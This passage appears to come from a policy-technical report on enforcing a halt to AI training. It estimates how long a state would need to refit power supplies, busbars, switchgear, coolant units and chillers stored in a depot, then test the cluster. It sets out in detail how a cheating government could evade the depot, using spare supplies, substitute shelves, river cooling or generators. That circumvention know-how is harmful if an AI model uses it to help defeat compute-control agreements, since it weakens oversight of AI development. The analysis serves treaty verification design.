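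The equipment is large because it has to supply a large load. Lenovo rates a GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. At the rated load, the reference cluster would need 189 megawatts before cooling and electrical losses. Indian Chemical News' *Siemens unveils reference architecture for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI factories* describes a design that needs 136 megawatts in total for every 100 that reach the computers. At that ratio, the reference cluster would need about 257 megawatts.

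### From the grid to the tray

Power arrives at high voltage, and transformers step it down. It then passes through switchgear, the breakers and switches that route power and cut off faults. Inside the building, the switchgear is usually main switchboards. The power next reaches the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load for the few minutes that backup generators need to start. Distribution cabinets divide the power among busways, metal ducts above the racks with conductors inside. Tap-off boxes clip onto the busway, and a power whip runs from each box down to one power shelf. The shelf feeds the busbar, which the trays clip onto as they slide in.

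*AI Reference Design #027* (2025), by Vertiv, which makes data-centre power equipment, lists the parts for 16 GB300 racks. Multiplying its quantities by 87.5 gives most of the counts below. The number of grid transformers is a guess that assumes units of about 100 megawatts each and one spare.

| Part | Reference cluster | What a crew does to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid transformers | About 4 | Drain the oil, unbolt, lift by crane |
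| Main switchboards | 350 | Disconnect the cables and unbolt |
| UPS units | 350 | Disconnect and unbolt, cabinet by cabinet |
| Distribution cabinets | 700 | Disconnect and unbolt |
| Busway runs | 1,400 | Unbolt in sections, above the racks |
| Tap-off boxes | 11,200 | Unclip from the busway |
| Power whips | 11,200 | Unplug |
| Power shelves | 11,200 | Undo two screws and slide out |
| Power supplies | 67,200 | Pull out by hand |
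| Busbars | 1,400 | Empty the rack, then unscrew |

Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #020* (2024), for 48 of the older GB200 racks, has the same number of busways and distribution cabinets per rack. It uses fewer, larger switchboards and UPS units. Scaled to the reference cluster, that would be about 117 switchboards and 233 UPS units.

The cables between the substation and the halls are the only part of the power distribution system that a crew might have to destroy to remove. They often run through long buried ducts, and crews usually cut old cable to get it out, so an agreement should leave them in place.

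Moving the backup power supply into storage would do little to prevent training, because the cluster can run without it. Electricians can route power around an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), and if the grid then fails, the operator loses only the work done since the model was last saved.

### Power supplies, shelves and whips

The power supplies are the quickest parts to remove. The technician pushes a release tab to the side, pulls the handle and slides the supply out of its shelf. NVIDIA designed the GB200's supplies to be replaced while the rack is running. To refit one, the technician pushes it in until it clicks, looks for a green light and checks its status in the management software. The supply may also need a firmware update.

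NVIDIA and Lenovo publish the steps for power equipment but no times, so the unit times here are estimates. At two minutes per supply, including unpacking, one person would need 2,240 hours for the whole cluster. With fifty people working at all times, the job would take under two days.

They could restart the cluster sooner than that, because the racks have far more supplies than they need. A GB300 rack with eight shelves holds 48 supplies of 5.5 kilowatts each, but its normal load requires only 25 of them and its peak load 29. Refitting 29 per rack would take the same fifty people about 27 hours. The spare capacity also makes faulty supplies nearly harmless. If one in a hundred failed after storage, most racks would lose none, and nearly all the others would lose only one or two.

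The state could also use this spare capacity to get around the depot. NVIDIA's GB200 racks also have eight power shelves and can run on four. If the state had another cluster of 1,400 GB200 racks that the agreement allowed to keep running, crews could take 24 power supplies from each rack, or 33,600 in total, without switching any of them off. If those supplies fit GB300 racks, they would be enough to run 1,344 of them at normal load, or 96% of the reference cluster. Inspectors would have to count power supplies in permitted clusters as well as in the depot, or have the owners remove the spare ones.

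A government could also buy substitutes. Lenovo's parts list for the rack includes power shelves from Delta and Liteon, and the manufacturer Flex sells its own 33-kilowatt, 50-volt shelf for the GB300. The trays accept anything between 47.5 and 51.5 volts. Telephone exchanges and mobile masts run on direct current at roughly that voltage, and technicians can often adjust their power supplies to fit this range, so a telecoms warehouse might have usable ones.

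Improvised supplies would work less well. Dozens of supplies feed one busbar, and if they do not share the load evenly, one can overload and shut down, which pushes more load onto the others. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes cables that link the shelves so that they share the load. The GB300's power shelves also store energy to even out the rack's demand, which rises and falls sharply as the GPUs calculate and exchange data in step. According to NVIDIA, the storage only smooths the load on the grid, so the GPUs would run without it, though the grid operator might object to the swings. NVIDIA also warns that unapproved parts void the system's safety certification, but this would do little to deter a government that was breaking a treaty.

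Storing whole shelves takes more work and removes the mounting as well as the supplies. In Lenovo's *Remove a power shelf from the rack*, a technician unplugs the whip, takes out the six supplies and the management module, undoes the two screws holding the shelf, and slides it onto a lift. The compute trays stay in place. Lenovo's *Install a power shelf to the rack* also requires a trained technician for refitting. Half an hour per shelf seems reasonable for a crew of two, or four hours per rack and 5,600 crew-hours for the cluster.

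Lenovo also sells the rack with only six shelves, for customers who do not want spare capacity. A crew in a hurry could reinstall only six shelves per rack and save a quarter of the time.

Storing only the whips separately would achieve little. Each is a 1.5- or 3.5-metre cable with an ordinary industrial plug at one end and a special connector at the other, and any competent electrical workshop that had the connectors could make more. Storing only the management modules would achieve even less, because the power supplies keep running without them.

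Power supplies should survive storage if the depot keeps them dry. Their weak point is probably the electrolytic capacitors, which hold charge and slowly deteriorate when they go for years without voltage. Depot staff could plug each supply in for a while every year or two as inspectors watch. Doing this for 67,200 supplies would be tedious but not difficult.

### The busbar

The busbar is the slowest part of the rack's power system to replace because it sits behind everything else. In Lenovo's *Remove the busbar*, the crew empties the rack as they would to remove the cable cartridges, but also takes out the management switches and power shelves. They loosen the same 54 screws on the cartridge bracket, then 12 that hold the busbar's bracket, then 5 that hold the busbar itself. They then lift the busbar slightly, swing its lower end outwards and slide it down out of the rack.

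Lenovo's *Install the busbar to the rack* gives these steps in reverse. The crew fits the top of the bar into slots in the frame, swings the bottom in, and tightens all 71 screws to 26 ± 1 inch-pounds. They then reinstall every tray and shelf.

The bar might take a crew of two an hour per rack. Refitting the 27 trays takes 13.5 hours at half an hour each, the shelves take four hours, and the two management switches take perhaps half an hour together. The total is 19 hours per rack, or 26,600 crew-hours for the cluster. Working around the clock, fifty crews would finish in 22 days and five hundred in a little over two.

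As with the cartridges, the owner could put the trays and shelves back in the racks instead of sending them to the depot. A restart would take about 12 hours per rack, at 15 minutes per tray. The accelerators would stay in the hall, where inspectors could count them, and the depot would hold only 1,400 copper bars. The bars would weigh 49 tonnes in total at 35 kilograms each, which is a guess from the middle of Lenovo's lifting range.

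A government that cheated by copying the busbars or cable cartridges would only avoid having to fetch the originals from the depot. Since the crew has already removed the cartridge bracket to reach the busbar, an agreement could also require it to remove the cable cartridges with very little extra labour.

A crew could try to bypass the busbar by connecting power supplies directly to the trays with heavy cables. The trays need 50 volts, but it can come from any source. Doing this safely for 25,200 compute trays would probably take longer than refitting the busbars, but it could get a few racks running early.

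| What goes into storage | Items | Unit time | Crew-hours to refit | Likeliest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supplies | 67,200 | 2 minutes | 2,240 | Spare supplies from permitted racks |
| Power whips | 11,200 | 5 minutes | 930 | New cables |
| Shelves, with supplies and whips | 89,600 | 30 minutes per shelf | 5,600 | Shelves from another supplier |
| Busbars, with trays and shelves kept in the racks | 1,400 | 12 hours per rack | 17,000 | Copied bars, which save only transport |
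| Busbars, trays, switches and shelves | 53,200 | 19 hours per rack | 26,600 | Copied bars, which save only transport |

In the row for whole shelves, the shelf count includes the power supplies and whips that are moved with each shelf, but the last row excludes them.

### Transformers and switchgear

There are far fewer parts upstream of the racks, and each is much harder to move. The best evidence on how fast a stored transformer can go back into service comes from a drill in March 2012. The US Department of Homeland Security, the manufacturer ABB, the utility CenterPoint Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute tested whether they could replace a failed grid transformer in about a week. T&D World's *Ready to Roll* (2013) describes the drill in detail.

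The crew started with three 200-megavolt-ampere transformers in storage at a factory in St Louis, Missouri. Together, they could carry more than twice the reference cluster's load. On Monday morning ABB's staff drained the oil to reduce the weight, partly dismantled the transformers and loaded them onto trailers. Six more lorries carried fittings and three tankers carried the oil. The transformers, which weighed 57 tonnes each, reached Houston, 900 miles away, late on Tuesday afternoon.

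Thirty-five experienced technicians began assembly on Wednesday and worked 12 to 14 hours a day. They fitted the bushings, the insulated terminals through which current enters the tank, then refilled and treated the oil and connected the conductors. The transformers carried load at 6.15 on Saturday evening, 5 days and 10 hours after the operation began. On-site work took about three and a half days and roughly 1,700 hours of labour.

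An ordinary transformer would take longer to install than these recovery transformers, which ABB designed for quick assembly. Their bushings can be connected without anyone entering the tank, and the oil work took less than a quarter of the usual time. The crew also had an existing foundation to use. DHS's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)* puts the conventional time at two months or more, but Electronic Design's *DHS Successfully Tests Rapid Recovery Transformers* reports a time saving of about 75%, which implies a conventional time of only about three weeks. The largest grid transformers can weigh hundreds of tons and often cannot travel by road, so transporting them could take longer than assembling them.

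The drill suggests that storing transformers would cause a delay of days at least and perhaps weeks. Extra crews would speed up reinstallation less than they do for power supplies, because the steps must be done in order and only so many people can work on one transformer tank. However, the cluster may not need the grid transformers. In Vertiv's drawing for the GB200 design, backup generators connect at the main switchboards, downstream of the grid supply. If a site has enough generators for its full load, it can train for as long as it has fuel. Reaching the draft agreement's limit takes 1.8 hours. Running generators at 257 megawatts for that long would burn about 125,000 litres of diesel, or about four road tankers.

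Removing the main switchboards would cut the accelerators off from both the grid and the generators. Vertiv's plan has four switchboards for every three needed to carry the load, so removing a quarter of them would not stop the cluster. A government that wanted to restart the cluster would need to reinstall only about 263 of the 350 switchboards.

To refit a switchboard, electricians bolt it down, reconnect its cables to the correct terminals and tighten every joint. They then commission it by testing the insulation at high voltage, confirming that the breakers trip when they should, and energising one section at a time. If a crew of four takes two eight-hour days per switchboard, the 263 boards would need about 4,200 crew-hours. Finishing in three and a half days would require fifty crews on duty around the clock, or at least 200 qualified electricians at any time. *The data center boom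 continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled labour already threaten American data-centre projects.

Waits for new power equipment are far longer. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives average lead times of 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear in the second quarter of 2025. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports lead times of three to five years for the largest transformers in 2026, and no free capacity at some switchgear suppliers until after 2028. pv magazine (2026) cites a similar estimate of up to four years. These delays don't apply to equipment already in storage, but they make it hard to replace a stored unit with a new one, so a state that lost or damaged its stored equipment could wait years for more. A government in a hurry would be more likely to take a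 transformer from a power utility than to order a new one.

A borrowed transformer may also be a poor electrical match for the units it runs alongside. After the 2012 drill, CenterPoint ran the new transformers alongside three existing ones that had half the impedance, or resistance to alternating current. Current flows more readily through lower impedance, so the new transformers never carried more than half their capacity in the following year.

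### Faults when the power returns

Bad joints are the most common worry with high currents, because even a tiny resistance produces heat. A power shelf at full output delivers about 670 amps to the busbar through one clip. If dirt or a crooked fit adds a thousandth of an ohm, the clip gives off about 450 watts in a space a few centimetres wide. Lenovo's narrow torque limits for the busbar screws help keep the bar straight so that every clip grips it properly. Electricians can look for hot joints with a thermal camera, but only when the racks are running under load.

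A crew in a hurry could create the same problem by refitting power shelves at only one end of a rack. The busbar is rated for 1,400 amps and the rack needs 2,700, which presumably works because the shelves at the top and bottom each supply about half. Four shelves at the top alone could nearly meet the rack's normal load, but they would push almost twice the rated current through the busbar.

Mistakes upstream can kill people. If current jumps through the air between conductors, for instance because someone left a tool inside a cabinet, it can cause an arc flash, an explosion of hot gas and molten metal. Schneider Electric's *Position the Cabinets*, part of the instructions for a large UPS, warns that installers risk shock, explosion and arc flash even while fastening the empty-looking cabinets together. A government might lose only a few links by skipping the inspection of fibre connectors,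 but if it skips the electrical tests, it risks losing a switchboard, a hall and some of its few electricians.

Smaller faults are routine. In the 2012 drill, a damaged connector on a protective relay delayed the work by nearly four hours on the last day, and the utility later switched the transformers off four times to correct their earthing. Swapping the cables of two of the three phases is another hazard, because it makes some pumps and fans turn backwards.

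### Higher voltages and separate power racks

Newer racks use fewer, larger power supplies. The shelf in Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) delivers 110 kilowatts from six 18.4-kilowatt supplies. The reference cluster would need about 20,000 supplies of that size to match its present capacity, instead of 67,200, so refitting would take less than a third of the time. The Vera Rubin busbar is liquid-cooled, according to NVIDIA, so a crew would have to drain it before removal and check it for leaks afterwards.

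The larger change is a move to 800 volts of direct current. NVIDIA says 50-volt racks start to hit physical limits above 200 kilowatts because the copper gets too bulky and the power shelves take up too much space. Raising the voltage reduces the current in proportion, so a 135-kilowatt rack would draw about 170 amps at 800 volts instead of 2,700 at 50 volts, and a poor joint would generate far less heat. NVIDIA plans to use 800 volts in its later Kyber racks, and Foxconn is building a 40-megawatt data centre in Taiwan for the same voltage.

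At 800 volts, the conversion from alternating current can happen outside the computing rack. One arrangement puts the power supplies in a separate rack next to it. This would suit a halt agreement fairly well, because a crew could disconnect the power rack and wheel it away without touching a tray, and an inspector could see the gap from across the hall. Restarting would also be quicker, since the rack could return with all its supplies inside. If the conversion happens at the edge of the hall instead, the only removable parts left in the computing rack would be cables and busbars. The agreement would then have to cover the large converters, which need the same heavy lifting and testing as switchgear.

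Substitutes would still be a problem at higher voltage. NVIDIA points out that the electric-vehicle and solar industries already use 800-volt equipment, so a government might adapt the power units from fast chargers. An 800-volt system is also more dangerous to work on than a 50-volt busbar, and a direct-current arc is harder to put out than an alternating-current one because the current never drops to zero by itself.

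Some owners have no busbar to remove. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes two versions of the eight-GPU B300 server, one that uses a busbar and one for older buildings that plugs into ordinary alternating current. The plug-in servers contain their own power supplies, and a cheat would need only a suitable socket and a replacement supply to start one.

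## Removing cooling

Removing the cooling stops both training and inference, just as removing the power does. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Systematic Approach for Universal Commissioning Plan for Liquid-cooled Systems*, safety margins in liquid cooling are so small that interrupting the flow causes an outage, equipment damage or both. A power supply works as soon as it is plugged back in, but a cooling loop has to be clean, full of the right liquid, and free of leaks and trapped air before anyone can safely run a GPU on it.

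### How the heat leaves the building

Coolant picks up each GPU's heat in narrow channels inside a metal cold plate. The coolant is usually PG25, a mix of water, about 25% propylene glycol, and chemicals that slow corrosion. Propylene glycol is an antifreeze that also keeps bacteria from multiplying. The coolant flows from the rack's manifold through hoses and the hall's pipes to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which transfers the heat to the building's water without mixing the two liquids.

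The building's water carries the heat outdoors. Schneider Electric offers two designs for halls of 3,456 GB300 GPUs, and the reference cluster would fill about 29 such halls. *7,536 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* uses fluid coolers, which are essentially large radiators with fans. *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* uses chillers, which are refrigeration machines. An agreement that mentioned only chillers would therefore miss buildings that use fluid coolers.

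The fan-cooled parts, which Lenovo lists as transceivers, storage drives and power distribution boards, heat the air in the room instead. Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* (2024) describes a design for 48 GB200 racks that removes 72% of the heat by liquid and 28% by air, using cooling units around the edge of the hall.

The cold plate has to stay with the accelerator. To remove it, a crew would have to open the tray at a bench and expose the processor. Refitting it would require a fresh layer of heat-conducting material. Everything from the manifold outwards can go into storage.

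### Taking out the manifolds

The manifolds are the most awkward cooling part to remove because a crew has to empty the rack to reach them, as with the busbar. In Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack*, the crew then takes out the cable cartridges, the busbar's bracket and a drip tray.

Next the crew drains the manifolds one at a time. They close the valves on the hoses, detach the hoses from the building's supply and put the ends in a 30-litre waste container. They then reopen the valves and blow air through the manifold with a compressor for about ten minutes, until coolant stops coming out. They may have to repeat this on the return side.

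The remaining work is removing screws. Two extension brackets have 30 between them, and dozens more hold the rails and the manifold. The whole job involves 106 fasteners, plus the 54 on the cartridge bracket. The 106 rises to 133 if Lenovo means 27 screws on each of two rails.

Lenovo doesn't say how long refitting takes. Two hours per rack seems reasonable for a crew of two to refit both manifolds and test for leaks. Adding 18 hours for the trays, shelves and management switches, and two for the cartridges, gives 22 hours per rack, or 30,800 crew-hours for the reference cluster. Once the racks are taken apart to this extent, the state could also store the cartridges and busbars with very little extra work.

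Keeping the trays in the empty racks would require fewer lorries but not much less labour. Coolant cannot circulate without manifolds, so the crew would still have to drain each tray, charge it with nitrogen and refill it at the restart.

### Disconnecting hoses and removing coolant distribution units

Crews can cut off the coolant without touching a tray. Each Lenovo rack has four hoses, two for supply and two for return. NVIDIA puts the manifolds' inlets and outlets at the back of the rack, where a technician can close a valve and pull off the hose. Storing all 5,600 hoses would be easy. Refitting them might take one person 20 minutes per rack, or about 470 hours in total, so fifty people could do it in a working day. Any supplier of industrial hoses could probably make replacements.

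The CDUs are a better choice because they are few and bulky. Vertiv's 48-rack design provides two for each group of eight racks, which would mean 350 for the reference cluster. Vertiv says each can remove 1,350 kilowatts of heat. Eight GB300 racks produce 1,080 kilowatts at their rated load, so one CDU could cool all eight even if none of the heat went into the air. The other is a spare, so a government in a hurry would need only 175 to cool the cluster.

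To take out a CDU, a crew closes the valves on both sides, drains the unit, unbolts the pipes, disconnects the power and control cables, and moves the unit out on a pallet truck. If refitting one takes a crew of four eight hours, refitting all 350 would take 2,800 crew-hours, and refitting only the essential 175 would take 1,400. With fifty crews working at all times, the essential units would take 28 hours.

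Where possible, the crew should separate the pipes at valves and flanges instead of cutting them, because welding them back together damages the thin oxide film that protects stainless steel. Restoring the film (passivation) means pumping acid through the pipe for 30 to 60 minutes, neutralising the acid and rinsing the pipe.

A CDU consists of pumps, a heat exchanger, filters and controls, all of which other industries use in large numbers. A government could build rough substitutes, and it would not need many, because 18 CDUs could cool 144 racks, enough to reach the draft agreement's limit in about 18 hours. As with power supplies, inspectors would have to count the spare units in permitted clusters as well as those in the depot.

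### What years of storage do to a cooling loop

Coolant that sits idle slowly damages the tubes. According to Vertiv's *Guidelines for Deployment of Single Phase Technology Cooling System* (2025), sediment settles out of the idle fluid and prevents a protective oxide layer from forming inside them. According to IBM's guidance for water-cooled servers, *Water cooling system specification and requirements*, pitting (corrosion concentrated in one spot) can cause leaks in copper tubes after about two years, which is shorter than many proposed halts.

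Draining the loop solves most of this but causes scale to form. Some liquid always stays behind, and as its water evaporates, the dissolved salts become more concentrated until they harden into a deposit. Even a thin deposit can restrict the flow in a cold plate, whose channels are a fraction of a millimetre wide.

Bacteria and fungi can also grow in a damp loop. Growth is a risk if the glycol falls below about 25%, according to *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, a 2025 working draft by Yaroch and Miller for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Rinse water left in the pipes can dilute a new fill below that level. According to IBM, fungi can block a cold plate without showing up in a water test.

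Rubber ages whether the loop is wet or dry. Yaroch and Miller advise technicians to inspect filter sealing rings for cracks, dryness and loss of elasticity, and the seals in hoses and quick connectors probably age similarly. Each of a rack's 27 trays has two coolant connectors, so the reference cluster has 75,600 connectors. If one in a thousand leaked after storage, about 5% of the racks would have a leak.

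Crews can protect manifolds and CDUs the same way as trays, by draining them and filling them with dry nitrogen. Vertiv already ships its CDUs this way. *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper*, an earlier Open Compute Project document, notes that a unit with no measurable pressure left is not necessarily damaged, since gas escapes slowly from sound equipment too.

The hall's pipes stay in the building and need the same care. Yaroch and Miller allow 24 hours between draining the rinse water and filling with coolant, or 72 hours if the pipes contain only stainless steel, rubber and plastic. If the gap is longer, the crew should purge the pipes with nitrogen and seal them. During a halt of several years, somebody would have to maintain that seal across the whole building.

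A state could avoid most of the damage by storing the chillers or fluid coolers instead of the CDUs, and running the CDU pumps at low speed to keep the coolant moving. Staff could then test the coolant every three months, as Yaroch and Miller recommend for working systems. But every hall would still have a working coolant loop, and the government would need only a source of cold water to use it.

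### Flushing, filling and starting the loop

Crews have to clean the pipes before connecting anything to them, or dirt would end up in the cold plates. In Yaroch and Miller's method, the crew fills the pipes with purified water and cleaning chemicals, then pumps the mixture through increasingly fine filters, from 50 micrometres down to 5. If all the water passes through the filter, each grade takes two hours, so four grades would take eight. If only a side branch passes through the filter, the job can take up to a day. The crew then rinses the pipes until the water coming out matches the water going in, blows them dry and fills them with coolant.

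Vertiv tells installers to flush the pipes with an external pump and connect the CDUs only afterwards, since debris could clog the CDUs' heat exchangers. This order helps a government that wants to restart quickly, because crews can flush the pipes already in the hall while the CDUs are in transit.

Refitted racks may need flushing as well. Yaroch and Miller give a minimum flushing time of 30 minutes per rack, and allow crews to reuse the fluid after filtering and testing it. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend filling racks in a separate room, where a leak cannot damage neighbouring equipment. Once everything is connected, the crew circulates the coolant for at least another 30 minutes while checking for leaks and letting out trapped air.

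The glycol concentration affects how easily the coolant flows and how much heat it carries. A technician can check it on the spot with a refractometer, a handheld instrument that measures how the liquid bends light. Other tests need a laboratory, but they need not delay the restart, because Yaroch and Miller recommend taking the first sample within one to three days of operation, when the GPUs may already be running.

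The building's water pipes have separate cleaning times if anyone has drained them. Duke University's *HVAC Water Treatment, Flushing and Cleaning* (2024), a construction standard for ordinary campus buildings, requires at least 24 hours of circulation for metal pipes and eight for polypropylene. IBM's older procedure for loops that hold more than 76 litres was written for computers, so it is a useful comparison.

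| Step | Published time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the hall's pipes, filtering all the water | 2 hours per filter grade | Yaroch and Miller |
| Clean the hall's pipes, filtering a side branch | Up to 24 hours | Yaroch and Miller |
| Clean and rinse a server loop with chemicals | 5 hours 15 minutes, plus draining and refilling | IBM |
| Flush one rack | At least 30 minutes | Yaroch and Miller |
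| Check for leaks and release air | At least 30 minutes | Yaroch and Miller |
| Clean the building's metal water pipes | At least 24 hours | Duke University |

Extra workers cannot shorten any of these steps, but a government could work on many loops at once. If every eight racks share a loop, the reference cluster has 175 loops. At 24 hours per loop, the work would take almost nine days with 20 sets of flushing pumps and filters, or one day with 175 sets. Inspectors could therefore learn more from a sudden purchase of flushing equipment than from the number of pipefitters a government employs.

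Starting the CDUs also takes judgement. Gonzalez and colleagues describe five stages: electrical inspection, mechanical inspection, filling and powering the circuits, setting the controls, and a full start-up. The crew begins with a low flow, raises it to the maximum, then deliberately creates faults to test the alarms. Electric heaters can stand in for the racks, so some of this work can happen before the racks are ready. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, considers CDUs the main difficulty in commissioning liquid cooling, partly because some CDU manufacturers had never supplied a data centre before. Data Centre Review's *A cleaner start* adds that the industry has struggled to agree on how to clean pipes before commissioning. Yaroch and Miller's draft has only a placeholder for guidance on replacing equipment in an existing loop, which is the case closest to a refit.

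A government that wanted only one quick run could skip much of this work. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* covers a May 2026 bulletin from a committee of ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers. The committee is mostly worried about faults that nobody notices at start-up but that damage equipment months later. For example, trapped air may not come out of the coolant until the loop has run hot for some time, so problems can appear weeks after the start.

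Slow corrosion would not interrupt a run that lasts only hours or days, but leaks and clogged cold plates could. They would also threaten the GPUs, which the government could not easily replace. The government would probably skip the laboratory tests and the alarm checks but keep the filters and the leak test. That would cut the unavoidable work to perhaps half a day per loop.

### Chillers, fluid coolers and makeshift cooling

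The outdoor equipment has to remove about 189 megawatts of heat. If each chiller handles 1.5 megawatts and the operator keeps a fifth more as spares, the cluster has about 150 chillers. They are heavy and often stand on a roof, so removing them takes a crane. If a crew of four takes two eight-hour days to reinstall one, reinstalling all of them would take 2,400 crew-hours, although the number of cranes might limit how fast the work can go.

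A government could work around missing chillers more easily than missing CDUs. Yaroch and Miller expect the coolant in the racks to run at 40 to 60°C, so the building's water can be fairly warm and still cool it. In cool weather, improvised radiators might be enough. The government could also rent chillers on lorries, but cooling the whole cluster would take 126 of them at 1.5 megawatts each, which inspectors or satellites could hardly miss. Thirteen would be enough for 144 racks.

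For a short run, the government might not need chillers at all. In 1.8 hours at full load, the reference cluster would produce about 340 megawatt-hours of heat, enough to warm 14,600 cubic metres of water (about six Olympic swimming pools) by 20°C. A site next to a river or reservoir could pump that much water through its CDUs, with coarse filters on the intake, and discharge it warm. Partial cooling would help too, because GPUs generally do more calculation per unit of energy at reduced speed.

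The air in the hall is harder to cool by improvised means. If GB300 racks release 28% of their heat into the room, the reference cluster's halls would need 53 megawatts of heat removed from the air, which would take about 350 of Vertiv's 150-kilowatt cooling units. Without those units, removing the heat with outside air that warms by 10°C would take 4,400 cubic metres of air a second. Several hundred large agricultural fans could move that much, but only if the halls had big enough openings. A few fans and an open loading door might be enough for one group of eight racks.

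| What goes into storage | Items | Unit time | Crew-hours to refit | Likeliest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoses | 5,600 | 20 minutes per rack | 470 | New hoses |
| Manifolds, with everything in front of them | 2,800 manifolds | 22 hours per rack | 30,800 | Copied manifolds, which save only transport |
| CDUs | 350, of which 175 are essential | 8 hours | 2,800, or 1,400 for the essential ones | Industrial pumps and heat exchangers |
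| Chillers or fluid coolers | About 150 | 16 hours | 2,400 | Rented chillers; river or reservoir water |
| Room cooling units | About 350 | 4 hours | 1,400 | Large fans and outside air |

All the unit times are estimates, and they leave out the flushing of the hall's pipes and the building's water.

### Air-cooled clusters

Some clusters have no liquid loops in the racks. Many eight-GPU servers use metal heat sinks instead of cold plates, and rows of fans push air through the heat sinks. The air passes through cooling units in the room, which transfer its heat to chilled water. Schneider Electric's *3818 kW, Tier III, NAM, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled & Air-Cooled AI Clusters* uses fan walls for this and packaged chillers outdoors.

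The removable parts are therefore the server fans, the fan walls and the chillers. Removing them avoids flushing inside the racks, and storing them is simpler because the fans contain no liquid. A cluster of 100,800 GPUs needs 12,600 servers. If each server has 15 fans that pull out by hand, refitting all 189,000 fans at one minute each would take 3,150 hours of work. However, fans from permitted servers of the same model would fit, so inspectors would have the same problem as with spare power supplies. The fan walls are harder to hide and to copy, but a government could start by putting back enough of them for a few hundred servers.

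The same Schneider Electric design includes liquid-to-air CDUs for older buildings. These move heat from the racks' liquid into the room's air, so they need no connection to the building's water. A cheat could use them to run a small group of GB300 racks in a hall whose water pipes are empty, as long as the room's air conditioning could remove the extra heat.

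## Testing a reassembled cluster before it can train

After the last part is refitted, operators still have to check the cluster for faults before training, because one bad machine or misplaced cable can hold up thousands of healthy GPUs. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, published by the AI company Imbue in 2024, is the most detailed public account of that search and describes how the company brought up 4,088 H100 GPUs in 511 machines. The H100 is older than the GB300, but no operator of GB300 racks appears to have published failure counts in the same detail.

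Testing starts with the smallest units because a fault is easier to find in one tray than in a job that spans a thousand racks. NVIDIA's Mission Control, software for running GB300 clusters, checks each tray, then each rack, then groups of racks, and finishes with a language-model job on made-up data.

### From power-on to a working rack

When the power returns, staff first check which trays respond. Every tray has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can start the tray remotely and report on its parts. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* calls for staff to account for all 18 compute trays, nine NVLink switch trays and eight power shelves in each rack, then start one test tray and read its logs. ASUS, which sells these racks, says its automated process sets up the operating system and cluster software on a GB200 or GB300 rack in about 30 minutes.

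About a tenth of Imbue's machines failed to boot. The causes included loose or misplaced cables, broken power supplies, bad drives, missing internal wires, and undetected network cards or GPUs. At the same rate, 2,520 of the reference cluster's compute trays would fail to boot. Some of Imbue's machines had clocks so wrong that the machines rejected valid security certificates and could not install software. A tray whose clock battery ran down in a depot might have the same trouble.

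Next, the operator checks each component's firmware (its built-in software) against a file of expected versions. NVIDIA (2025) lists more than 30 version numbers for one release of the GB300 software. That release also fixed faults that a crew could easily mistake for bad hardware, such as a timeout that could crash a tray and a software deadlock that made GPUs appear busy.

If the versions don't match, the operator has to update them in a set order. For an NVLink switch tray, NVIDIA estimates 12 minutes for the management controller, four for the start-up firmware and two for a programmable chip. With further updates and several reboots, an hour per tray seems a fair guess, though many trays can update at once. Imbue found that upgrading only half of a cluster could corrupt the state of the InfiniBand network's management software.

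Each compute tray can then test its own GPUs. NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* describes four levels of testing and gives times for four-GPU machines of the older Hopper generation:

- The first level takes under 2.5 seconds and mostly checks software.
- The second takes under two and a half minutes and adds the GPU's memory and its connection to the CPU.
- The third takes under ten minutes and makes the GPUs do heavy calculation at high power.
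- The fourth takes under 45 minutes and adds a longer memory test and rapid swings in power demand.

According to NVIDIA's *Diagnostics*, those swings expose unstable power delivery, which would be a particular concern after crews had refitted the power supplies. All 25,200 trays can run the tests at the same time, so testing the cluster takes no longer than testing one tray.

The rack tests check whether the 72 GPUs work as a unit. For a GB200 or GB300, NVIDIA instructs operators to run the whole bandwidth test inside one rack, because otherwise the data could travel over the network between racks and the result would not measure NVLink. Mission Control also has each rack solve a very large system of equations, first briefly and then for longer as a stress test. By default, Mission Control stops the whole single-rack sequence, including the tray checks, after four hours. A healthy rack should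 presumably finish sooner.

### Testing the network between racks

A bad link can look healthy until it carries traffic. Imbue's network had about 10,000 links, and many ports flapped or produced errors only in use. Its engineers wrote a program that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. An ordinary exchange between GPUs would not have fully loaded every port, since GPUs in the same machine send data to each other over NVLink. Most ports exceeded 97% of their theoretical capacity, and some switches crashed temporarily. Imbue kept the ports that survived and disabled the rest or sent them for repair.

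To check new machines later, Imbue sent data through their network cards for about 15 minutes. A test of that length can catch a link that flaps often but can miss one that fails rarely. For example, a 400-gigabit link that gets one bit in 10^15 wrong makes an error every 42 minutes on average. If the errors are random, a 15-minute test would miss them about 70% of the time.

The operator also has to compare the cabling with the plan. Imbue's management software could not at first detect the network's 320 switches, although they had power and cables. The plan was wrong because it split the top layer into eight networks with no path between them, and crews had to rewire that layer. A refitted cluster would have a correct plan, so a few swapped fibres would be a much smaller problem. Nobody seems to have published how long it takes to check the cables against the plan, but the software part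 should take minutes.

Gaps in Imbue's racks caused another fault. Switch ports registered temperatures above 70°C even while carrying no data, because hot air flowed back to the front through open spaces between the switches. A crew that puts back only some of a rack's switches would need to cover the empty slots.

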